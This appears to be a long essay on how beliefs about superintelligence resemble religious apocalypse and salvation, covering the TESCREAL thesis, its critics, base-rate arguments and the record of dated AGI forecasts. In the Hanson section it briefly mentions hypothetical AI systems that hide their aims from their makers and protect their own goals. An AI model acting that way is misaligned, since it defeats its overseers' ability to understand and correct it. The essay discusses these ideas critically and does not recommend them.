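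Extinction is not much like hell, though, because the damned go on suffering. The closest thing to hell in this literature is "Roko's basilisk", a 2010 LessWrong post which suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for years, and few rationalists have defended the argument. Another difference is that the Christian judgement sorts people by their faith and how they lived, while in the AI version nearly everyone shares one fate, which depends on whether a few engineers did their job properly.

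### Resemblance, descent and motive

People who notice these parallels go on to make three different claims, often without saying which:

- **Analogy:** the ideas are alike.
- **Historical descent:** writers on AI got their ideas, directly or through others, from religious thinkers.
- **Present motive:** people today build or fear AGI because it meets a religious need.

A reader can check an analogy between religious ideas and ideas about superintelligence by comparing texts. Showing that one came from the other requires evidence of who read or taught whom. Claims about motive are harder to check, because they concern what living people want and what they would do if they wanted something else. None of these claims implies the others. For example, Vox's writer at first assumed that religious and AI thinkers had separately reached similar answers to the same fears about death and meaning,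 in which case the ideas would be similar without one having come from the other.

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argues that Christians in the Middle Ages began to see technology as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost in the Fall, and that this hope survived in later projects, from space flight to artificial intelligence. The ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Eriugena taught that Adam resembled God partly because he too was a maker, and called the mechanical arts "man's links with the Divine". Monasteries that combined prayer with work became centres of engineering. In the 13th century, Roger Bacon sought an elixir that would give people something like the resurrected body Paul had described. Francis Bacon later dismissed alchemy but still hoped to overcome death, "for the glory of the Creator and the relief of man's estate".

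Vox reports that historians see "a straight line" from the medieval theologians to Kurzweil. That is too strong for the evidence it gives. Eriugena came before Kurzweil and said something similar, but so did many people whom Kurzweil never read. Jewish stories about the golem, a clay figure that rabbis brought to life and that sometimes turned on people, contain the hope and the fear without the Christian theory of Adam. They fit the idea that people keep reinventing the same story at least as well as they fit a line of descent, although one link is on record: Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of automatic control, called his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.*

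The better evidence that ideas about superintelligence descend from religious ones is more recent. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, had argued for decades that people needed a religion without revelation. He was a friend of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest who believed that evolution was drawing all minds together towards God, and he wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's best-known book. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce later used Huxley's word in naming their World Transhumanist Association. So the movement that taught many people to hope for superintelligence got its name from a man who openly wanted a substitute for Christianity. It is harder to say how much of Teilhard's theology the movement also took on.

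In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, finds four features of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in the work of Moravec and Kurzweil: a world split between good and bad, a feeling of not belonging in it, the promise of a new world, and purified bodies for those who will live there. Evolution takes the role that God had in the older texts. Geraci also thinks that such books help robotics researchers win prestige and funding, which gives even an author with no spiritual needs a reason to write them. His account fits Moravec and Kurzweil very well because he built it from their work, but it applies less to a risk advocate who wants to preserve the existing world.

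In *Artificial Religion* (2026), the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh makes the widest claim. He argues that Western religious patterns of thought form a hidden "grammar" for AI, and that people think they need AI partly because of universal existential needs, which they would have even without that religious inheritance. His account may well be right, but it is difficult to test. If the grammar is usually invisible, engineers' own reports of whether they have it can't settle the question.

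Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on Twitter that he sometimes thought much of the enthusiasm for AGI was "misplaced religious impulses from people brought up in a secular culture". He was well placed to judge his colleagues' motives, but this was only a musing.

In *AGI Is Sacred*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people idealise whatever they hold sacred, treating it as purer, more unified and longer-lasting than ordinary things. He says Christians and Jews did this to God when they went from many flawed deities to a single perfect one, and that people have lately done it to AI.

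He starts by extending past trends, under which many organisations would build many specialised systems that improved at roughly steady rates and went out of date as rivals overtook them. He then lists 13 ways in which discussions of AGI depart from this picture. They usually assume a single machine that is good at everything and pursues one coherent plan without internal conflicts. It never becomes harder to change as it ages, as large programs do, and its values sit in a separate part that can stay fixed for ever. It can persuade anybody of anything and hide its aims from its makers, and it appears too suddenly for anyone to learn from mistakes. These discussions also treat the people who try to influence its arrival as the most important in the world, like priests.

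Hanson says he took these assumptions from discussions of AI risk, so his target is mainly risk advocates. The list is useful because readers can check whether anyone has given a reason for each item. Some risk advocates have, for example by arguing that a system capable of long-term planning would tend to protect its goals. The danger also doesn't require all 13 assumptions. A machine that was better than people at persuasion and planning could do great harm without being perfect at either. Hanson also expected AI to be more specialised than today's chatbots, which use the same model to write code, translate and give legal advice. But several companies sell rival models that go out of date within months, much as he said.

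### The TESCREAL thesis

Noble traces belief in machine salvation to monks, while Gebru and Torres trace it to eugenicists. In *The TESCREAL bundle*, published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, they set out to explain why companies are trying to build AGI. Gebru, a computer scientist, now runs the research institute DAIR and says Google fired her for raising concerns about language models. Torres, a philosopher, spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it.

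They described how the acronym came about at a public event in 2023, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. While drafting the paper they kept having to explain that the same person belonged to several movements, so they took a letter or two from each:

- **Transhumanism** holds that people should use technology to re-engineer their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman".
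- **Extropianism** was the first organised transhumanist movement. Max More and Tom Morrow founded its institute in 1988, and it combined boundless growth in intelligence with free markets.
- **Singularitarianism** expects self-improving AI to surpass people and change the world faster than anyone can follow.
- **Cosmism**, in the modern version set out by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in 2010, wants uploaded minds and sentient machines to spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
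- **Rationalism** is the outlook of the LessWrong community, many of whose members conclude that AI matters most.
- **Effective altruism** uses evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible. It began with global poverty and has moved a good deal of its attention to AI.
- **Longtermism** gives great moral weight to the far future, because most of the people who will ever live may live then.

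Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top, because longtermism turns the other hopes into a moral theory. The theory depends on very large numbers. *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview by the writer R. U. Sirius (2023), includes one of Torres's main examples, a calculation by Bostrom. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the future could hold 10^52 digital lives. The expected number is then 10^50. An action that lowers the risk of losing that future by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20, saves 10^30 lives on average. Bostrom's own figure is lower, a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. For anyone who accepts the calculation, almost any present harm looks small next to a slight improvement in the odds, so building AGI safely becomes the most important project.

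First-wave eugenicists tried to change whole populations over generations by getting some people to have more children and others fewer. From the 1970s, genetic engineering offered a second method, altering individuals directly. Gebru and Torres treat modern transhumanism as part of this second wave. The claim of common ancestry relies on Huxley as the link between the two waves, because he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres says philosophers call the newer version "liberal eugenics" because it would leave the choice to individuals, but doubts it would stay liberal in practice.

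They also argue that old attitudes survived with the old idea. Leading figures on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence in messages from 1996. Bostrom apologised in 2023 for a racist message he had written there. His 2002 paper on existential risk listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will have more children than intelligent ones, alongside nuclear war. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described a measure that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested for rating people. It subtracted points for an IQ of 100 and added them only for an IQ above 120. According to Globaia's guide, which summarises their paper, the measure also rated work on AI highest and work on poverty or climate low.

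The evidence about people and money is easier to check. Bostrom was an Extropian in the 1990s, helped found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, co-wrote the first book on it and hoped to create "transhuman" AGI. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, received $100,000 from the Canadian branch of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute after his doctoral thesis, and Musk and Thiel were early funders of DeepMind. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman has also put tens of millions of dollars into longevity research and written that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants".

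Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which Torres calls "essentially an EA company". Gebru said in 2023 that most of its money had come from Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist and cryptocurrency executive who later went to prison for fraud. Amazon and Google have since invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so her claim fits its early funding better than its current funding.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page on the paper by Gebru and Torres, gives their conclusion that the moral framework behind much of the drive to AGI has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics. They also argue that companies use talk of "benefiting humanity" to avoid being held to account. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test for safety, instead of an all-knowing one. This advice is sensible whether or not the link to eugenics holds, because nobody can write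 a complete safety test for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

DeepMind and OpenAI grew out of a small circle of people who hoped for, or feared, superintelligence when hardly anyone else took it seriously, and the record of friendships and grants supports this quite well. The link to eugenics is weaker, because later thinkers kept less and less of Huxley's thinking. First-wave eugenicists did terrible things mainly by coercing people and ranking their worth, and someone can want a machine that cures ageing without wanting to do either. Torres told Sirius that even altering embryos to prevent horrific diseases could be permissible in some circumstances, and objects mainly to enhancement. AGI's supporters may have inherited from eugenics the habit of treating intelligence as a single quantity on which people, and now machines, can be ranked. That habit deserves criticism, but many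 people outside this circle also picked it up from IQ testing.

### The objections and Torres's replies

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan gives the concept some credit for pointing out shared assumptions that outsiders would otherwise miss. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon get very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections.

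Brennan complains that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Habryka has said he has never met a cosmist. Buterin and Alexander are both on Globaia's list of influential rationalists, but they spent last autumn arguing about whether the more careful AI companies should stop.

Torres has partly conceded the point. When Sirius, who used to edit a transhumanist magazine, said that many transhumanists he knew were liberals or leftists, Torres agreed. They replied that TESCREAL is meant for a techno-utopian outlook that grew out of parts of these movements, and especially for its worst features, which Torres thinks have become the most influential. They cited James Hughes, a democratic socialist and transhumanist, as an example of a better strand with less influence than Bostrom.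 Hughes and Eli Sennesh have called the idea a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together incompatible philosophies. Torres's answer is reasonable up to a point, but it turns TESCREAL from a set of seven ideologies into a name for the parts of them that Torres dislikes, and few people in any of the seven movements will recognise themselves in that description.

The grouping is more problematic when applied to policy. Torres says that accelerationists and doomers want the same techno-utopian future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Gebru calls their visions "two sides of the same coin". But Brennan points out that Torres, like Yudkowsky, supports a halt to AI research, perhaps a permanent one. On that policy question, Torres is therefore closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is.

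The charge of guilt by association applies most clearly to the eugenics argument, which infers what people at AI companies want now from what Huxley or people on a 1996 mailing list said. The philosopher Seth Lazar has called the thesis "highly polemical" and said that it leaves out other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that polemical is in the eye of the beholder. Gebru gave a more substantial defence at the Truthdig event, saying that the members go to the same conferences and take part in each other's movements. This is a fair reason to study them together, but it does not make each of them answerable for what the others believe. Gebru's stronger examples are those in which a named person gave money or started a company.

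Many AI researchers hold none of these views, and Sirius asked how common they were in Silicon Valley's boardrooms. Torres agreed that many executives would not even use the word "transhumanism", but suspected they would support merging AI with the brain and colonising space: "that's the water that these people swim in". Torres thinks the ideology motivates only the race to AGI, not AI in general, so an engineer who improves weather forecasts is not a counterexample. Torres names profit as the other factor in that race. Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a time, as Truthdig noted, but Torres knew of hardly anyone else who had embraced the label.

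Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are harder for the thesis to explain. Both helped to invent modern machine learning, and Gebru says that neither used to be part of the bundle. Torres recalls that longtermists once struggled to interest them in superintelligence. Gebru attributes Bengio's change of mind to conversations with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and links Hinton's to his former student Sutskever. She may be right about how they heard the arguments, but they could also have changed their minds because of what AI systems began to do. If every expert who comes to fear AI is treated as a convert, no expert's opinion can count as evidence against the thesis.

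Torres argues that the bundle is dangerous because belief in a utopia can lead to violence. While reading about utopian movements that killed people, Torres noticed that many combined belief in a perfect future with the view that good ends justify the means, and concluded that longtermism had both beliefs. The political theorist Elke Schwarz made a similar point to Vox: "if something is sacred it's worth doing the worst things for".

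Brennan answers that philosophers argue about repugnant cases all the time and that effective altruists mostly refuse to follow such arguments to the end, which they call "getting off the crazy train". The conduct Torres objects to is largely fundraising, advising governments and learning how to talk to journalists. Brennan has a good point about the main organisations, but Brennan's own reporting on the Zizians described people who did act on a strange theory, so the danger is real.

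Concern about AI also doesn't depend on trillions of digital people. *Response to Torres ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century and suggests that good policy might reduce the risk by 1 to 10%. A 1% reduction would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.17 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, this reduction would save about 13 million lives on average, without counting anybody not yet born. The result depends on Ord's estimate, which is a guess. Brennan therefore thinks that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they believe AI may kill everyone within thirty years.

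*More Everything Forever* (2025), by the astrophysicist turned science journalist Adam Becker, covers much of the same ground as Gebru and Torres. Becker describes an "ideology of technological salvation", which treats every problem as one that technology can solve, demands endless growth and promises an escape from death and other human limits. He argues that its physical claims are mostly wrong. Mars, for example, would be a worse place to live than Earth even after most of the disasters that people propose to flee, and exponential trends like those Kurzweil relies on always run out. These arguments don't depend on whether the beliefs came from Christianity or eugenics. They are weaker against people who warn about AI risk, because their concern requires only that a machine people cannot control is possible, and not that Mars settlements or immortality are.

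### Stories about AI in America and China

If Christianity shaped the way Americans imagine superintelligence, people in countries with other religious traditions might imagine it differently. The American writer Annalee Newitz made this comparison in New Scientist with the Chinese science fiction author Chen Qiufan, according to a summary by the Russian news site 72news.ru. Newitz argues that superintelligence as Bostrom popularised it copies a Christian picture in which an almighty God rules through a class of priests. In Newitz's account, pessimists and accelerationists quarrel like sects over what God intends, and Western films and novels depict machines that save or punish people. Newitz thinks these images end up in regulation.

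Chen Qiufan says that Chinese tradition has no single almighty God, and that its gods are more like powerful neighbours, each with a job to do. He thinks this makes it easier for Chinese readers to imagine AI as a tool, an official, an assistant or a family member. In his view, Americans ask who will save or condemn them, while the deepest Chinese fear is of being late for another industrial revolution.

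Some official statements fit his account. Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* describes an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on 13 September 2026, in the week after Coxon's resignation. Chen worried most that deepfakes and influence campaigns would damage social stability, and then about cyberattacks that harvest personal data. He did not mention human extinction. However, a security minister in a one-party state has reasons to put social stability first that have little to do with inherited ideas about gods.

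Chinese fiction is also more varied than the contrast suggests. In *Artificial Gods*, a Chinese collection of 14 stories, AI can be a powerful destroyer or an innocent creature, according to Shine's *Science fiction writers imagine an AI future*. Liu Cixin, who wrote *The Three-Body Problem*, comes close to cosmism. According to Chen Xi's *AI points to the future of Earth's civilization* (2026), Liu said in October 2026 that evolution had prepared humans for the Earth but not for the universe, and that AI pointed to the future of the planet's civilisation. He thought this future would have meaning even if it did not belong to humans. He got the idea from science fiction rather than a church, possibly Western science fiction, since he has long named the English novelist Arthur C. Clarke as a major influence.

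## Whether resemblance to religion is evidence against a belief

Critics who point out religious parallels usually expect readers to trust the forecasts less, but few explain why they should. Thelot concludes more openly than most that the similarities make warnings about AI "of less concern in the making of policy" and more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay that began as coursework for a religious studies class, is more cautious. Its author is 95% sure that predictions of an AI apocalypse parallel religious narratives and that this should lower their credibility at least somewhat, but doesn't know by how much.

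Thelot applies the conclusion only to warnings about AI. Boosters' promises of abundance and endless life resemble scripture at least as closely, so a policymaker who discounts the warnings because they resemble religion should discount the promises too.

### The genetic fallacy

The usual objection is that this reasoning commits the genetic fallacy, judging a claim false because of where it came from. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and tobacco companies brought this up when other countries considered bans. But smoking causes cancer regardless of who noticed it first. Likewise, what Teilhard de Chardin believed has no effect on whether superintelligence will arrive.

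Boudry nevertheless defends much of the reasoning that goes by this name. He thinks the origin of a belief is irrelevant only to someone who has strong independent evidence for it. If a mathematician can prove that there is no largest prime number, it doesn't matter that she first heard the claim while drunk. But people at a Ouija séance believe a spirit is present because they see a glass spell out words. Once psychologists found that the sitters push the glass themselves, with tiny movements they are unaware of, the moving glass was no longer a reason to believe in spirits.

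Yudkowsky, probably the best-known person warning about AI risk, agrees that a belief's origins matter. In his essay *The Genetic Fallacy* he asks what could make a belief reliable if not the process that produced it. People trust a move suggested by the chess computer Deep Blue because they understand how it searches for moves, even though they can't check the search. So his allies can't dismiss every question about where their beliefs came from as a fallacy.

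*When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) distinguishes unreliable sources from "anti-reliable" ones, which are wrong more often than right. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time. Someone who got a belief from an eight-ball has no good reason to hold it, but it may still be true. Only an anti-reliable source would make the belief probably false. Klement thinks such sources are rare, though he suggests that an astrologer who makes very detailed predictions about a person's life might be one.

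AI forecasts are more like an astrologer's detailed predictions than an eight-ball's yes-or-no answers. A forecast that specifies a kind of machine, a decade and the fate of everyone alive can be wrong in many ways. If it rested only on religious longing, it would very probably be false, as almost any detailed guess is. This objection counts more against a booster who promises immortality and the settlement of space by 2045 than against a risk advocate who says only that people might lose control of some future machine.

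Klement also discusses arguments that start from the fact that people believe something. Some Christians argue, for example, that so many people have believed the story of Jesus because it happened. A critic can fairly answer that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains the belief just as well, which weakens that argument without showing that Christianity is false. The same reply would answer someone who argues that superintelligence is near because hundreds of people at the leading laboratories expect it, if the critic could show that they expect it because they long for salvation. But explaining why an engineer believes in superintelligence would not answer an argument based on a system having done two days of that engineer's work without help.

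### The demand for apocalypses

A better version of the argument is that people like stories about the end of the world, so these stories spread whether or not there is any evidence for them. This version doesn't depend on tracing ideas back to a church. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor writes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

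Landau-Taylor sees the same pattern each time. Intellectuals describe something that would end civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Some of them then use much looser assumptions to describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years for the apocalypse and then loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. He objects mainly to the leap from "possible in principle" to "happening soon".

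If Landau-Taylor is right, public fear of AI is very weak evidence of danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new technology causes mass alarm nine times in ten when it threatens civilisation and six times in ten when it doesn't. Alarm is then only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, which should hardly change anyone's mind. Alarm would be evidence against danger only if people panicked more often over harmless technologies than over deadly ones, and Landau-Taylor doesn't show that they do.

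Landau-Taylor's history also suggests that the demand isn't a fixed part of human nature. He finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1860s some intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took almost no notice. The fear became popular only after the First World War, and it began with evidence, because people had seen what industrial weapons could do and reasoned, correctly in his view, that later ones would be worse. He also lists scenarios that never caught on with the public, including engineered pandemics, but a lack of popular fear isn't evidence that the risk is low.

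### "The AI Messiah"

A post with this title on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a man who tells you that God is coming to Earth, maybe in 200 years but maybe in 20. He says that people will have heaven on earth if they have prepared properly, and that otherwise they will all die, or worse. The author claims that most arguments for large investments in AI alignment (research on making AI systems do what people want) have the same form. Humanity has heard many claims like this and all of them have been wrong, so the author gives these arguments almost no weight. Expert surveys wouldn't change this much if the experts came from the community making the claim.

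The author was writing for the people being criticized, and they replied at length. One reader asked which past claims had "this form", and offered three warnings that would have sounded just as wild. In 1942 a physicist says atomic weapons are coming. In January 2020 a doctor wants to lock down a province because of a new disease. In 1519 a scout tells the Aztec emperor about strangers in giant boats, and some priests think a god has returned. The emperor remembers that the priests are always wrong, ignores the news and loses his empire. Historians doubt that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods, but the story shows that people can describe a real danger in religious terms. The three examples are weak evidence of how often such warnings come true, because the reader picked successes with hindsight and left out the physicists, doctors and scouts who raised false alarms.

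Another reader asked what you should think if the man could show that praying to this god worked, that prayers were becoming more effective and that companies had already made billions from industrialised prayer. AI does differ from religion in that anyone can test a chatbot today. But a sceptic who thinks AGI is far off already agrees that chatbots work. Prayers that worked would be evidence of a god, but much weaker evidence that he would remake the world within twenty years.

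A third reader, who was considering a career in AI safety, conceded that people often hear convincing arguments for strange conclusions that turn out to be wrong, so it can be sensible not to act on an argument just because it convinces you. This reader also admitted that effective altruists, like religious fundamentalists, are willing to take weird ideas seriously. But the reader thought effective altruists reason better than most groups that expect the end of the world, though most such groups would say the same about themselves.

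The best reply to the comparison with religion was that a believer's psychology matters only when you can't judge the claim yourself. If a man who is always cheerful tells you that it's a lovely day, he would probably say so in any weather, but when you are outdoors you can look up and see for yourself. His cheerfulness would matter only if you were indoors with the curtains drawn. Similarly, a machine-learning researcher who can follow the technical arguments about AI can ignore the psychology of the people making them, but a member of parliament with one afternoon to spend on the subject mostly can't judge those arguments directly, and so has more reason to care who is talking and why.

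The author later softened the argument but still thought that messianic claims about AI were very likely wrong. People from cultures shaped by Judaism, Christianity or Islam might simply use religious language to express their hopes and fears about AI, and the author warned against letting that language make us complacent.

### Two hundred failed dates

The post appealed to a base rate, meaning how often claims of this kind have come true, but didn't calculate one. Thelot mentions an online list of more than 200 occasions on which someone publicly predicted the end of the world. Take it as 200 failures and no successes. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success next time by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of attempts:

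(0 + 1) / (200 + 2) = 1/202, or about 0.5%

Adding these numbers keeps the answer above zero, since 200 failures can't prove that the next attempt will fail. The 0.5% is a starting point for someone who knows only that AI is the subject of another prophecy.

Evidence can then raise the probability. A probability of 1/202 equals odds of 1 to 201, and 10% equals odds of 1 to 9. Getting from 1/202 to 10% means multiplying the odds by 201/9, or about 22, so the evidence must be about 22 times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it's false. Reaching Alexander's 25% takes a factor of 67, and reaching 90%, which Zvi considers reasonable, takes about 1,800.

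A factor of 22 is demanding but not absurd. Three independent findings, each three times as likely if the claim were true than if it were false, would be enough, because their combined factor would be 27. The difficulty is finding independent evidence. If ten researchers all changed their minds after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, their agreement is little more evidence than one opinion.

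The failed prophecies aren't independent either. Three of them come from the Puritan minister Cotton Mather, who revised his date twice, and most of the prophets were interpreting the same scriptures. If the 200 failures count as only 50 independent ones, the starting probability rises to 1/52, or about 2%. Evidence about six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false is then enough to raise it to 10%.

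### Choosing the reference class

The reference class, meaning the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is, doesn't have to consist of prophecies. It could be secular, such as the eight or so popular fears since 1918 that Landau-Taylor's article describes: new weapons in general, nuclear explosions, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and global warming. None has destroyed civilisation. Laplace's rule gives the next such fear a 1 in 10 chance of coming true, which is at the top of the 5 to 10% range that the median AI researcher gave in Grace's survey. This is weak evidence about AI, because the rule gives 50% when there are no cases, and eight fears that didn't come true aren't enough to lower that very far.

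General-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, make up another reference class. If someone counts two dozen of them, none of which killed everyone, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/26 chance, or about 4%, that AI will. These technologies all transformed the economy, which gives some support to the view that AI will too, although a technology that had changed nothing wouldn't be on the list. But steam and electricity took decades to spread, which is evidence against expecting the change within a few years.

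A trend can break. *Memetic Judo #1*, a post that collects replies to people who compare risk advocates to doomsday prophets, gives the example of horses and mules in the United States, whose numbers have fallen back below 10 million. Railways had increased the demand for horses, so a horse dealer in 1900 who relied on past inventions would have expected the car to do the same.

Experts' forecasts about technology have a mixed record. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine", and within about a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If even one expert forecast in ten comes true, the starting probability for an expert's prediction of AGI is 10%, not 0.5%. But *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* warns that expertise may be narrow. A doctor can read a scan better than an eight-year-old but may be no better at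 foreseeing an apocalypse. Similarly, AI researchers know much more about what they can build than about whether it would kill everyone.

| Reference class | Failures, with no successes | Starting probability | How much likelier the evidence must be if the claim is true, to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious dates for the end | 200 | 0.5% | 22 times |
| The same dates, treated as 50 independent ones | 50 | 1.9% | 5.7 times |
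| General-purpose technologies that could have killed everyone | 24 | 3.8% | 2.8 times |
| Secular fears since 1918 | 8 | 10% | Already there |

The starting point thus varies twentyfold depending on the reference class, and there is no formula for choosing the right one. Boosters and risk advocates belong in different classes. Boosters promise a utopia, as many of the failed prophets did, while risk advocates are closer to the people who feared nuclear war and overpopulation. Amodei belongs partly with each group, so his predictions should be judged against both track records.

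Anyone who gives up on reference classes altogether still needs another way to estimate the risk. In an exchange in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, one side complains that people who call historical rates arbitrary offer no alternative and appeal only to uncertainty. The other side sees no reason to be more than 90% confident that AI will advance at a survivable pace. That amounts to starting from a 10% chance of disaster without explaining where the 10% comes from.

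### Nobody records an extinction

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* points out that no one can look back on a history in which humanity died out. This is a problem for counting failed predictions of extinction, because historians could never have found a correct one, however great the danger was.

If the inhabitants of each of 1,000 planets heard ten forecasts of their extinction, one after another, and each forecast had a 10% chance of being right, about 349 planets would survive all ten. Historians on every surviving planet would find ten failed forecasts and might well conclude that the forecasters were foolish, but historians on a planet that was never in danger would find the same record.

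Philosophers disagree about whether such a record is evidence of safety. Suppose there are also 1,000 safe planets, all of which survive. A historian who doesn't know which kind she lives on might reason that 1,000 of the 1,349 surviving planets are safe, so hers has about a 74% chance of being safe, up from 50% before she considered its survival. Others would say she was bound to find herself on a surviving planet, so she has learned nothing and should stay at 50%.

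This selection problem applies to predictions of extinction, but not to forecasts of mass unemployment or of AGI by a certain year, because people would be alive to see those come true. Nor does it apply to most of the 200 religious dates, since everyone would have noticed the Second Coming. People would also notice the utopia that AI boosters predict. Most of the secular fears Landau-Taylor discusses were of disasters that would have left survivors. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and people lived to see that he was wrong. In 1932 the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europeans, and civilisation survived.

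Some predicted disasters don't happen because people act on the warnings. Landau-Taylor treats pollution as an apocalypse that never came, but he also says that most wealthy countries forced industry to clean up in the 1970s. People who campaigned for the cleanup could fairly say they had been right. AI risk advocates mostly say what will happen unless companies and governments change course, so if governments act and nothing terrible happens, it will be hard to tell whether the warning was wrong.

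### Psychological explanations of disbelief

People also have reasons unrelated to evidence for disbelieving in catastrophes. Normalcy bias is the tendency to assume that life will go on as usual and to underestimate disasters one has never experienced. Landau-Taylor describes something like it in Europeans who thought before 1914 that humanity was outgrowing great wars. It's also unpleasant to think that AI may keep your children from growing up, or may soon do your job better than you can. A professor who has said for thirty years that machines can't think has a reputation to protect. Financial motives can push people toward either belief or disbelief.

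When a critic says that risk advocates believe in doom because they crave an apocalypse, a risk advocate can reply that the critic can't bear to face one. In 1941 C. S. Lewis called this way of arguing "Bulverism", which means assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining what led him to his error. Both explanations may be true, even of the same person at different times. They would help to settle the question only if someone could show that one bias was much stronger than the other among the people in this debate.

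Lists of past scares don't show that a new fear is unfounded. The blogger algon33, in *The Doomers Were Right*, sets out the familiar argument that people once said television would destroy reading, coffee shops would destroy the social order and machines would put textile workers out of work, yet the world has thrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fear of AI to the old fear of coffee. But machines did put many hand weavers out of work, and it was little comfort to them that later generations would be richer. People have also taken some dangers too lightly, such as asbestos and leaded petrol.

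A resemblance to religion is a good reason to look harder at an argument. When a forecast about AI ends in salvation or doom, as a sermon might, a reader should check whether the forecaster got there from evidence or from hope. Landau-Taylor asks for a complete argument that skips no critical step. A risk advocate needs to show that people can build superintelligence, that they may do so soon, that they could lose control of it, and that this could kill everyone. A booster needs to show the first two steps as well, and then that a lack of intelligence keeps people sick and poor and that the owners of the machines would share the proceeds. If a critic finds good evidence for every step, the resemblance to religion is not a reason to dismiss the forecast.

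## How predictions by believers and sceptics have fared

One way to judge a belief about the future is to check how earlier forecasts turned out. The claim that superintelligence is imminent can be tested this way because it comes with a date or at least a number of years, whereas the expectation that it will arrive some day can't be proved wrong, because there is always more time. Believers and sceptics have both put dated forecasts and doubts in writing, and enough time has passed to check some of them. Nobody has yet been able to score a prediction that AI will kill everyone.

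### Believers' dates

Believers have often been wrong about dates. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023, but he also said he would be surprised if it came after 2030, and that date has not yet passed. Musk said in an interview in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years. By April 2026 AI could outdo most people at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but few thought it had overtaken the smartest human at everything.

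Some risk advocates have also expected too much too soon. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) revisited a fast scenario for which he had seen reasonably compelling arguments. In that scenario, AI would be able to succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person eight hours by August 2025. That didn't happen, and he concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than in earlier years but without very large jumps.

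The best-known dated forecast is "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project, a small group led by Kokotajlo, published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI companies automate their own research during 2027. The group called 2027 their single most likely year but said their medians were somewhat later. In early 2026 they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that the progress they could measure had run at very roughly 65% of the predicted speed, and that most of their looser, qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that speed, something the scenario puts two years away takes about three. The 65% is the more useful result, because the group graded their own predictions and qualitative ones are easier to pass.

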